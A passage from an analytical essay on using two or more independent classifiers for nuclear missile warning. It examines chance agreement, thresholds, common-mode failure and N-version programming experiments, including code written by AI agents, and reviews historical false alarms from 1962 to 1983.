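with *t* measured in years. Ten minutes is about 0.000019 of a year. If each system raises 100 false alarms a year, a ten-minute window produces about 0.4 chance agreements a year. If each raises two a year, it produces about 0.00015, or one in 6,600 years. Cutting both rates by a factor of 50 makes chance agreements 2,500 times rarer, while cutting the window by the same factor makes them only 50 times rarer.

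At the assumed base rate of one attack in a million days, an alarm from both systems in the noisier pair would be genuine about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the quieter pair. The systems in the earlier example are quieter still, with about one false alarm every three years each. If they had to agree within ten minutes rather than a day, their shared alarm would be genuine almost 99 per cent of the time. The even odds in that example therefore depend on the false-alarm rates, the base rate and the width of the window.

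Marsh made such a calculation for the American system. She assumed that radar and infrared sensors together produced one false alarm a year. She reasoned that an accidental launch would require two alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out the order. For intercontinental missiles, the second alarm would have to follow the first within 27 minutes, which would happen about once in 19,500 years. Marsh considered this figure pessimistic because it included pairs of alarms from the same kind of sensor. If each kind produced half of the alarms, the formula above would give about 39,000 years.

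The weak point is the false-alarm rate of one a year, which Marsh derived from the six threat assessment conferences. If all 255 display conferences of 1983 had been false alarms, split evenly between satellites and radar, the same formula would give 1.7 chance overlaps a year. NORAD also evaluated real missile tests, so this is not an estimate of the actual rate, but the expected time between chance overlaps changes from tens of thousands of years to a few months depending on which events one counts.

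#### A test with neutrino detectors

Physicists have checked the formula on working detectors. *SNEWS*, by Antonioli, Fienberg and colleagues, describes a network designed to alert astronomers to a supernova in our galaxy when at least two neutrino detectors, in different laboratories, raise an alarm within ten seconds. Each detector may produce no more than one alarm a week on average. A given pair would then agree by chance about once in 580 years, according to the formula. Four detectors form six pairs, so a chance agreement would occur about once a century, the highest rate the designers would accept. With more than four detectors, they would need lower alarm rates or a three-detector rule.

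In a 2001 test, the physicists lowered the detectors' thresholds and widened the window to 400 seconds so that there would be enough chance agreements to count. The detectors in Japan and Canada raised 334 and 187 alarms during 24 days of shared operation. The formula predicted 24 agreements between them, and the physicists found 30. For the other two pairs of detectors, it predicted 123 and 41 agreements, and the physicists found 149 and 52.

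All three counts were a fifth to a quarter above the prediction. Antonioli and colleagues attribute this to alarms that came in bursts, whereas the formula assumes steady rates. When they shifted one detector's record by many different intervals and counted the accidental matches each time, the averages were 25, 134 and 46. The real counts were within the normal spread around these averages, so there was no sign that the detectors' alarms were connected.

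Because bursts are dangerous, the designers added a safeguard. If a detector has recently been unusually noisy, its agreement with another detector does not trigger an automatic alert, and people check it first. The designers expected this check to delay about 4 per cent of true alerts.

Supernova alerts are far easier to trust than warnings of nuclear attack because supernovae are more frequent. Astronomers expect one in the galaxy about every 30 years, so with one false alert a century, roughly three alerts in four would be genuine. If a nuclear attack occurred once every 2,700 years, the same false-alert rate would mean that only 3 or 4 per cent of agreed alarms were genuine.

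#### Clumps and windows

Bursts can also arise inside a single system. Turner's hypothetical system counted apparent missile launches and issued a warning when it counted 11 within five minutes. With 20.6 false detections an hour, arriving one at a time, it would issue two false warnings a year. But if the software failed to recognise two sensors' signals as the same event, and so counted each natural event as two launches, the same number of detections would produce 149 false warnings a year. If two systems both had this fault, they would issue false warnings within ten minutes of each other almost once a year by chance, instead of once in 6,600 years. So even if the two systems were completely independent, they could produce far more false alarms than their designers expected.

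Narrowing the window also loses some true matches. *Methods and results of the IGEC search for burst gravitational waves* recommends a window that loses between 5 and 30 per cent of them. That may be acceptable in astronomy, but it would be too high for missile warning, where even a 5 per cent loss would exceed all the attacks missed by the strict pair in the example. The delay between a satellite's report and a radar's is partly predictable, and Turner suggested that the window for a second warning could open after a set delay. If the radar alarm must come after the satellite alarm, the factor of two in the formula also disappears. Requiring the two reports to describe the same launch area and heading would rule out many of the remaining chance pairs.

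### Lowering the thresholds

The first table keeps each classifier's threshold the same under every rule, so the comparison is misleading. A classifier usually calculates a score and signals an attack if the score exceeds a threshold. If one alarm is enough for action, that threshold has to be high. If a second system must agree, designers can lower both thresholds to detect some of the attacks they would otherwise miss, and still have far fewer false alarms than when one alarm was enough.

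How much detection designers can recover depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve on quiet days and another of the same width, centred higher, on attack days. To match the example, the two centres must be about 5.4 standard deviations apart, with the threshold 3.1 above the quiet-day centre. If designers lower both thresholds to about 2.84, each system detects 99.5 per cent of attacks, and its daily false-alarm probability more than doubles, to 0.0022. Under the both-of-two rule, the pair then detects 99 per cent of attacks, the same share as the original single system. Their joint false-alarm probability is about five in a million, 200 times lower than the single system's.

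A fair comparison of the rules holds one kind of error constant. The right-hand column below shows what each rule detects when designers set the thresholds for an overall false-alarm probability of one in a million per day.

| Rule | Attacks detected, thresholds unchanged | Attacks detected, one false alarm in a million days |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 99% | 75% |
| Either of two | 99.99% | 91% |
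| Both of two | 98.01% | 98.01% |
| Two out of three | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| All three | 97.03% | 99.70% |

With unchanged thresholds, either-of-two looks best and all-three looks worst. When the false-alarm rates are equal, either-of-two does worse than every rule that requires agreement, and all-three is nearly as good as two-out-of-three. A second system also lets a government detect more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. A single system could match that rate with a higher threshold, but it would then miss a quarter of all attacks.

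These exact percentages depend on the assumed bell curves, and nobody outside the warning agencies knows whether real scores resemble them. The far ends of the curves affect the percentages most and are the hardest parts to check.

Turner reached a similar result by a different method. He defined an attack as at least 20 missiles in five minutes and assumed that a system detected each missile with probability 0.7. A threshold of 11 detections then gave the 95 per cent chance of warning mentioned above. A system that only confirmed another's warning could use a threshold of eight, which it would reach in 99.87 per cent of 20-missile attacks. With that change, the rule requiring all three systems to agree would catch 99.6 per cent of attacks instead of 85.74 per cent, with one false warning in 24,000 years. The two-out-of-three rule at the original threshold would catch 99.27 per cent, with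 one false warning in 4,200 years. The three-system rule with the lower confirmation threshold would therefore catch more attacks and produce fewer false warnings, although its warnings could take longer.

In Turner's example, using the lower threshold for confirmation under the two-out-of-three rule increased false warnings from one in 4,200 years to one in 31 years. Turner lowered the threshold only for confirmation. If designers lower it for every alarm, and a single alarm still wakes people or alerts bomber crews, those smaller actions will happen more often.

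Designers must also decide how to divide the permitted errors between two different sensors. *Coincidences between Gravitational Wave Interferometers and High Energy Neutrino Telescopes* (2008) works through such a case, with chance agreements fixed at one a year. If the neutrino telescope accepts weaker signals, it produces more false alarms, and the gravitational-wave detector must become stricter to compensate. Past a certain point this loses more real events than it gains, so the best setting for the telescope is neither very strict nor very loose. In *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992) proved that designers lose nothing by using the same decision rule at two sensors whose noise is independent and follows a bell curve. An infrared satellite and a radar are unlikely to be so alike, so this result may not apply to them.

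Designers must set the thresholds from limited data, so a classifier that stays below the permitted false-alarm rate in the sample may still exceed it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, chose the lowest threshold that met the limit in each of 1,000 simulated data sets, and about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-alarm rate above the limit. They recommend a somewhat higher threshold, calculated so that the chance of exceeding the limit stays below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. This precaution matters more under a both-of-two rule, because if each classifier raises twice as many false alarms as intended, the pair raises four times as many.

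## Independence and common-mode failure

The calculations so far assumed that one system's false alarms are unrelated to the other's. Building the systems independently, with separate teams, separate code and a ban on communication, does not guarantee that they will fail independently, because people who have never met can make the same mistake. When one cause makes several systems fail at the same time and in the same way, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

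*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that early software practitioners took "independent" to mean mainly that the development teams did not talk to each other, and assumed that independent failures would follow. An inspector can check for contact between teams by looking at contracts, staff lists and code, but can check independence of failure only from records of how often the systems fail together. Good systems rarely fail together, so their records contain little evidence.

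### The beta factor

Engineers often express this dependence as a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a system's failures that come from causes shared with its partner. Let *p* again be each system's daily probability of a false alarm. Shared causes set off both systems with probability β*p*. Each system also has false alarms of its own, with probability (1 − β)*p*, and these coincide only by chance. The probability that both raise a false alarm is therefore very nearly

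β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

In the earlier example, *p* was 0.001. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, the first term is 0.00005 and the second only 0.0000009. Requiring agreement makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, instead of the 1,000 times expected if the systems failed independently. The table uses the same illustrative systems and base rate of one attack in a million days.

| Beta factor | Joint false alarms per day | Gain over one system | Average time between joint false alarms | Probability that two agreeing alarms mean an attack |
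|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000-fold | 2,700 years | 50% |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 91-fold | 250 years | 8% |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 20-fold | 54 years | 2% |
| 20% | 0.0002 | 5-fold | 14 years | 0.5% |
| 40% | 0.0004 | 2.5-fold | 7 years | 0.2% |

The joint probability cannot fall below β*p*, so the gain cannot exceed 1/β, however good the two systems are. Cutting each system's false-alarm probability tenfold would make chance agreements a hundred times rarer, but shared false alarms only ten times rarer.

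The other remedies from the previous section also become much less effective. If a shared cause can trigger false alarms in all the classifiers, adding a third and requiring all three to agree leaves the joint probability at about one in 20,000, instead of one in a billion. Narrowing the time window does not help either, because a shared cause sets off both systems at once. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, the earlier pair of systems, each with two false alarms a year, would have a shared false alarm every ten years, instead of a chance agreement every 6,600 years.

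If 5 per cent of each system's misses are shared, a both-of-two rule misses slightly fewer attacks, 1.94 per cent instead of 1.99 per cent, because more of the misses fall on the same attacks. Under an either-of-two rule, the same overlap raises missed attacks about sixfold, from 0.01 to 0.06 per cent.

Nobody has published a beta factor for missile warning. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 British study of hardware whose scanty data gave values between 7 and 40 per cent. Values in that range would limit the gain to between 14-fold and 2.5-fold. Littlewood also doubts that the beta factor stays constant as systems improve, since engineers may remove the faults found in only one system and leave the shared ones. In the example, if they cut each system's false alarms from 0.001 to 0.0001 a day without reducing the shared 0.00005, the beta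 factor would rise from 5 to 50 per cent, and the second system would only halve the number of false alarms.

### Where shared failures come from

The most obvious source of common-mode failure is a shared input, such as infrared data that contain a misleading reflection. Systems with separate sensors still share an environment. Littlewood describes a 1987 model by Hughes in which two identical pumps must start in an emergency. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Hughes counted maintenance policy as part of the environment, so two warning systems could share a bad environment if technicians gave both the same wrong setting.

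A small difference in timing or data is sometimes enough to keep two systems from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues report that Tandem, a computer manufacturer, ran two identical copies of its software on loosely linked machines, and that this arrangement survived 82 per cent of the failures caused by software. Many of those failures required an exact internal state that the two machines did not reach at the same time. A program that mistakes sunlit cloud for a rocket would probably do so on both machines despite such small differences.

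The specification is another source of common failures, because every team needs some shared description of what the program must do. If it leaves out a new type of research rocket, every team can follow it correctly and still produce a program that raises a false alarm at the first launch. When one team finds an error in the specification, the managers may send a correction to all the teams, which also passes information between them. Isolating the teams can also make specification errors more likely. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because separating the teams would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch such errors.

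Two programs can also fail together because they share a processor, compiler or mathematical library. Boeing and Airbus both guarded against processor faults by using different processors. The component that compares the verdicts is also shared, and the usual models do not include the possibility that it fails.

If classifiers cannot communicate while running, one cannot pass an error to another. They can still fail together if they share a misleading input, a bad specification or a faulty library, or if the separate teams that built them found the same parts of the task difficult.

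### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically that when teams find the same inputs difficult, their programs do not fail independently, even if the teams work completely separately. They considered all the programs that teams might write for a task and defined θ(*x*) as the share that would fail on input *x*, so an input with a high θ is hard for everyone.

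A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Now choose two programs separately. On a given input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)², because the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ². By the definition of variance, that average equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

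P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value for independent failures. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that on 99 per cent of quiet days no program raises a false alarm, and that on the other 1 per cent sunlight strikes the clouds at an angle that causes 10 per cent of programs to raise one. A typical program then raises a false alarm with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a day, as in the earlier example. Two programs raise one together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times the probability if they failed independently. Requiring both programs to agree therefore makes false alarms only ten times rarer.

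No program in this example influenced another. But if one raises a false alarm, the day must be an awkward one, so the chance that the other program does the same is 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. The calculations in the previous section required the programs' false alarms to be independent given that there is no attack, and that condition includes both clear nights and sunlit storm fronts. Programs that are independent on each kind of day can therefore be dependent over the whole year.

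A low failure rate doesn't show that programs fail independently either. Independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread over the inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, programs failed on average on two inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10 per cent of them to fail. Reducing the failure rate of a majority vote to below one in a billion would take five independent programs, but it took seventeen from this population. If an input causes more than half of the programs in a population to fail, a majority vote will usually fail on it, and adding programs makes that more likely.

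The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might write. A particular pair can do better, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. But nobody can calculate θ for a real warning task, because that would require many separately written programs.

### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different algorithms or programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint probability becomes

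P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose program A relies on brightness and raises false alarms only on days with awkward sunlight, while program B relies on movement and raises them only on days with a strong aurora. Each condition occurs on 1 per cent of days and gives the affected program a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the two conditions never coincide, the programs never raise a false alarm together. If the conditions are unrelated, they coincide on one day in 10,000, and the chance that both programs raise a false alarm on a given day is one in a million, the same as for independent failures. If awkward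 sunlight affects both programs, that chance rises to one in 10,000.

If two systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a given day, and their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm that day is one in a million. Negative covariance can lower that chance only to zero, but positive covariance can raise it to as much as one in a thousand. Most of the benefit of using different methods therefore comes from avoiding a large positive covariance. The same reasoning supports checking infrared data against radar.

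Littlewood shows that if there is no reason to prefer two systems of type A to two of type B, using one of each is better on average. In his worked example, which uses invented data, a mixed pair fails with probability 0.066, compared with 0.091 and 0.076 for the matched pairs. Even the mixed pair fails more than twice as often as it would if its two systems failed independently, which would give a probability of 0.029. Littlewood thinks that negative covariance, which would make a mixed pair more reliable than independence implies, may be very rare in practice.

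### The Knight and Leveson experiment

By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Reliability calculations for such systems usually assumed that the two programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using a task close to missile warning.

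The task was a simple anti-missile program and came from an aerospace company. The program received up to 100 points representing radar reflections, checked them against 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of reflections fitted inside a circle of a given radius.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the program in Pascal from the same specification. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other but let them use any reference books. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and checked the results against another program that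 had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, the average version failed on about 700 of the million tests, and the worst failed on 9,656. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of these tests, three on 343 and four on 242. On two tests, eight versions failed.

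Even programmers working far apart sometimes wrote versions that failed on the same tests. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 of the tests that version 8, from Virginia, failed. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would have shared an average of 0.3 failures. However, of the 162 pairs with one version from each university, 126 never failed on the same test.

In the published counts, averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two versions failed together on 13 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. Adding a second, separately written program therefore gave a 54-fold gain, equivalent to a beta factor of just under 2 per cent. If the versions had failed independently, the gain would have been about 1,900-fold, so the actual gain was only about 3 per cent of that.

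These figures measure failed tests, not wrong launch decisions. A version failed a test if it crashed or got any of 241 outputs wrong: 225 entries in a table of intermediate results, 15 in a list and the launch decision. It could therefore fail a test and still make the right decision. Knight and Leveson did not report how often two versions wrongly decided to launch, which would be the nearest equivalent of a joint false alarm. The 2 per cent figure is thus only a rough guide to what a pair of warning classifiers might achieve, and it excludes failures of sensors or equipment.

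Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one version. One fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the other two points seen from any one of them are either in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the second case. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. The students gave "surprisingly similar" answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the task had been hardest.

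### The dispute over the result

The critics were mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics also objected to the quality of the versions, calling the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and one complained that the versions came from a class project. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also knew of no evidence that more testing removes shared faults in particular. Testers may overlook the same inputs that programmers do.

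Avizienis and his colleagues also pointed to a UCLA project with six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults its programmers removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But the project did not test whether the versions failed independently. Counting identical faults cannot settle that question, because seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the Virginia and California programs often caused failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

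Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a more technical objection. He argued that coincident failures matter only if the programs produce similar wrong answers, because comparing their outputs would otherwise expose the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that cannot produce a result has also failed. Joseph's objection is partly valid for a program with 241 outputs, but not for a classifier whose only outputs are "attack" and "no attack". If two such classifiers are both wrong when there is no attack, both have output "attack", so there is no disagreement to expose.

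The small scale of the experiment is a fair criticism. The programs ran to a few hundred lines each, and many faults in large systems arise where components connect. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs, but it held in a NASA experiment that used twenty versions of an aerospace program from four universities. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports that these versions did not fail independently either. John Kelly, one of the critics, co-wrote the paper.

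### Later experiments

*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports the best result for separate teams. In Hong Kong, 34 student teams wrote the aircraft navigation program used in the NASA experiment, working from a corrected specification. In 100,000 tests, 30 of the versions never failed, and the other four produced 57 coincident failures. Based on the individual failure counts, about 63 would be expected if the versions were independent. One pair failed together 25 times, compared with eight expected by chance, but another pair never did, compared with 17 expected.

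So failures can be close to independent, at least in total, although only three versions failed often enough to affect the count. Cai and colleagues credit the cleaner specification and better training. A majority vote of three versions was roughly 460 times more reliable than a single version, after correcting an error in their simplest calculation. That calculation gave about 15,000 times because it counted each coincident failure against only one group of three, whereas any two versions belong to 32 such groups.

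AI coding agents now make it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original Knight and Leveson specification to agents from five systems and had them write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Forty-eight versions passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, at least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the versions failed independently.

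Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Changing the programming language did little to prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different languages therefore doesn't provide the difference in method that matters for Littlewood and Miller's covariance.

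Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad version, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the original average. Without it, the average version failed on 173 tests, so voting helped mainly by overruling that one version.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve language models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all three came from the same model, the vote achieved 27 per cent. Varying the instructions given to the models made almost no difference.

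Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as values at the limits of the permitted range, than on ordinary ones. This is a bad sign for early warning, where unusual conditions cause many of the false alarms. The exact percentages may not apply to other systems, because Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, and many of their models were small or old.

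### Whether several versions beat one good one

Several programs may be worth having even if they do not fail independently. Hatton argued in IEEE Software in 1997 that three ordinary versions with a majority vote would be more reliable than one excellent version for the same effort, even though versions fail together more often than they would by chance. He also expected the advantage to grow as the versions improved.

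In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) tested the second claim on data from the Knight and Leveson experiment, where groups of three versions were on average 19 times more reliable than single versions. They removed the worst versions one at a time to imitate a better development process. The advantage fell to sevenfold with four versions removed, then rose to 47-fold with nine removed and 92-fold with fifteen. This broadly supports Hatton, though the later figures are based on very few failures.

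The NASA data suggested the opposite. Groups of three were only about twice as good as single versions under the conditions where single versions were most reliable, but 64 times better under conditions where single versions failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but conclude that nobody can safely assume the advantage will grow.

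In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the gain from adding a second program can rise or fall as programs become more reliable. In the sunlight example, 10 per cent of programs raised a false alarm on the hard days, and the gain was tenfold. If better training reduces that 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the gain rises to 20-fold. But suppose there is also a rarer condition, on one day in 10,000, that causes a false alarm in half of all programs. If the teams solve the sunlight problem completely and leave the rare condition untouched, each program becomes 21 times more reliable, but the gain falls to twofold.

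Particular groups can also differ greatly in reliability, which an average doesn't show. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three in the Knight and Leveson experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Six of the 27 versions never failed, so any of them alone would have done as well as the best group, but nobody could have identified them before the million tests. A government that buys two or three classifiers gets one particular combination, which may be far from the average. A beta factor measured on early versions may also no longer apply after the developers have corrected the faults they found.

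## What past false alarms show about a second source

Knight and Leveson's experiment, and those that followed it, tested programs in isolation. In a working warning system, errors also come from sensors, exercises and the equipment that transmits a classifier's output. A second classifier can catch such an error only if the error never reaches it, or if it interprets the same data differently from the first. In past false alarms, either was true less often than one might hope.

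| False alarm | Cause | What other sources showed | Could a second classifier have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moorestown, October 1962 | Processing: a test tape, with a real satellite overhead | Nothing, because the overlapping radars were not in operation | Only if the tape did not feed it |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Processing: test data in live computers | No missiles in the raw satellite data | Only if it took data straight from the sensors |
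| NORAD, June 1980 | Communications: a faulty chip after the verdict | No missiles on displays fed by the sensors | Only with its own line to the command posts |
| Soviet satellite, September 1983 | Sensor: sunlight that the software took for missiles | No confirmation from the visual picture or the radars | Possibly, and more probably with another satellite's data |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | A real event, wrongly interpreted | No launches from US missile fields | Probably not, because it would have judged the same rocket |

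The evidence behind these entries is uneven. US senators and auditors investigated the 1979 and 1980 alarms and published their findings. Most of what is known about the 1983 alarm comes from participants' recollections and later technical analysis. Russia had still released no official details of the 1995 alarm five years after it happened.

### Sunlight on the sensor: 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is the best case for a second classifier, because the computer misclassified a signal that another program might have classified correctly. The satellite system had entered service that year. Its designers had positioned the satellites to view the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth's disc. From that angle, a rising missile stands out against black space, and the long path through the atmosphere absorbs much of the sunlight reflected from below.

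Forden and colleagues worked out the probable cause of the false alarm. Shortly after midnight at Petrov's bunker near Moscow, the satellite on watch, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a line, which can happen near the autumn equinox. High clouds over Malmstrom would then have reflected sunlight to the satellite, with too little air above them to absorb it. Different clouds catching the sun in turn would explain why the number of reported launches kept rising, eventually to five. Forden and colleagues acknowledge that they are guessing about the clouds.

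If they are right, the angle the designers chose to keep sunlight out made this reflection stronger. Two teams writing separate programs would probably both have trusted that angle, since it was part of the satellite's design. A second program reading the same infrared data could still have avoided the error, for example by calculating from the date and orbit alone when the sun, the missile fields and the satellite would line up, but somebody would first have had to think of doing this.

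A second satellite with a different view was a more reliable fix, and the next year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping one over the eastern Atlantic as a backup.

Accounts differ on how Petrov reached his decision. Forden and colleagues emphasise his doubt that a real attack would be so small. Saalman, Saveleva Dovgal and Su (2023), in *Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-Building Measures*, write that a duty officer waited for the ground-based part of the system to corroborate the warning, which it never did. Waiting for the radars would have used up half the available time, because they could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. An officer who relied on the number of missiles would not have needed a second source.

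Forden and colleagues think the system may have forwarded its warnings to the General Staff automatically, without going through Petrov, since he recalled callers asking him for more information.

If Petrov was right about American plans, the small number of missiles was strong evidence against an attack. In the earlier example, an alarm from one system multiplied the odds of an attack by 990. Suppose that only one attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, and that false alarms usually show only a few. An alarm showing five missiles would then multiply the odds by only about ten. With these illustrative figures, the low count is as strong evidence against an attack as the lack of an alarm from a second system would be. Petrov would not have seen the count if he had relied on two classifiers that returned only "attack" or "no attack".

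### Simulated attacks in live systems: 1962 and 1979

In October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told a national command post that a nuclear attack seemed to be under way. According to Saalman and colleagues, the operators were confused because a satellite came over the horizon just as a test tape was simulating a missile launch from Cuba. Overlapping radars should have been available to confirm or rule out the attack, but they were not operating. The account traces to a list of mishaps that A. Phillips compiled in 1998, and Saalman and colleagues do not say how long the doubt lasted.

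A two-confirmation rule would have stopped the Moorestown false alarm only if it treated the lack of data from the missing radars as "no attack". A rule that did this would also have blocked a true warning from Moorestown at the height of a crisis.

Two isolated classifiers receiving the same mixture of tape and live radar data would both have received the simulated missile. A classifier connected only to the live radar would have had only the satellite to classify, a much easier task because a satellite's path is predictable.

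On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a full-scale Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, attributes the alarm to test data accidentally entering the live warning computers. Other accounts, including those of Forden and colleagues and of Saalman and colleagues, describe a training or exercise tape that someone loaded by mistake. The descriptions are compatible, but GAO's highlights the underlying problem, which was that NORAD tested software on the same system it used to watch for missiles.

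The alarm was hard to dismiss. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that it looked unmistakably like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. It also didn't look like a local glitch, because it appeared at more than one site. UPI (2019) reports alarms at several defence locations. But these sites were all displaying the output of NORAD's computers rather than data from separate sources, so their agreement showed only that the lines between them worked.

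The raw satellite data showed no launches, which exposed the error. Saalman and colleagues add that officers also checked with the early warning radars and found no sign of an attack. Meanwhile, at least ten fighters had taken off, and missile launch centres had received a preliminary warning. Forden and colleagues write that US leaders looked at the satellite data before deciding whether to launch a massive counter-strike, but Saalman and colleagues mention only officers. The record in Hart and Goldwater fits the second account better, because the alarm led to a threat assessment conference but not to the missile attack conference that would have brought in the President.

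Two isolated classifiers downstream of the test data would both have returned "attack", and both results would have fit the data, since a good simulation resembles an attack. A trained classifier might even have reported unusually high confidence, because its developers would have had no records of real nuclear attacks and would probably have trained it on simulated ones. To return a different result, the second classifier would have needed its own sensor feed, taken before the point where the test data entered.

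NORAD also used isolation, but to separate testing from live operation. It spent $16 million on an off-site test facility with computers equivalent to the live ones. A pair of classifiers would need the same protection. Engineers would want to test the two together, along with the component that compares their outputs, and the simplest way is to send both the same simulated attack. If somebody left that input connected, both classifiers would produce a false alarm at once, even if their teams had built them independently.

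### A fault after the verdict: 1980

In June 1980, NORAD's own assessment was correct throughout. The false alarm came from a faulty chip in a multiplexer, a device that put the results into messages for the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

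Defense Secretary Harold Brown described three incidents to President Carter in the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The alarm on 28 May lasted six seconds, and staff recognised it at once as an anomaly. The alarm on 3 June lasted about 30 minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, it began at about 2.26 a.m. Eastern time, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre also received reports of submarine-launched missiles.

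Within minutes, staff at all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The numbers differed only because the chip corrupted the messages to each post differently. If it had put the same twos into every message, the numbers would have matched across the posts, as they did in 1979.

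Ending the alarm took longer than recognizing that it was false. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Standard procedure required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off when such a conference was called, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Two isolated classifiers at NORAD would not have prevented any of this, because both would have returned "no attack" and the chip would still have put twos into the messages. A second classifier could have helped only if its verdict had reached the command posts through separate equipment and the command posts had compared the two verdicts themselves. Strategic Air Command's direct sensor displays already allowed that kind of check, but the controller did not yet have to consult them before alerting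 the crews.

NORAD's repairs focused on the messages its computers sent to other command posts. Staff received a display of these messages, which they had previously been unable to see. NORAD also stopped sending line checks in the form of attack warnings. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, a number that the sender calculates from a message and the receiver recalculates to detect changes. This catches a fault only if the sender calculates the number before the message reaches the faulty part; otherwise, the corrupted message will pass the check.

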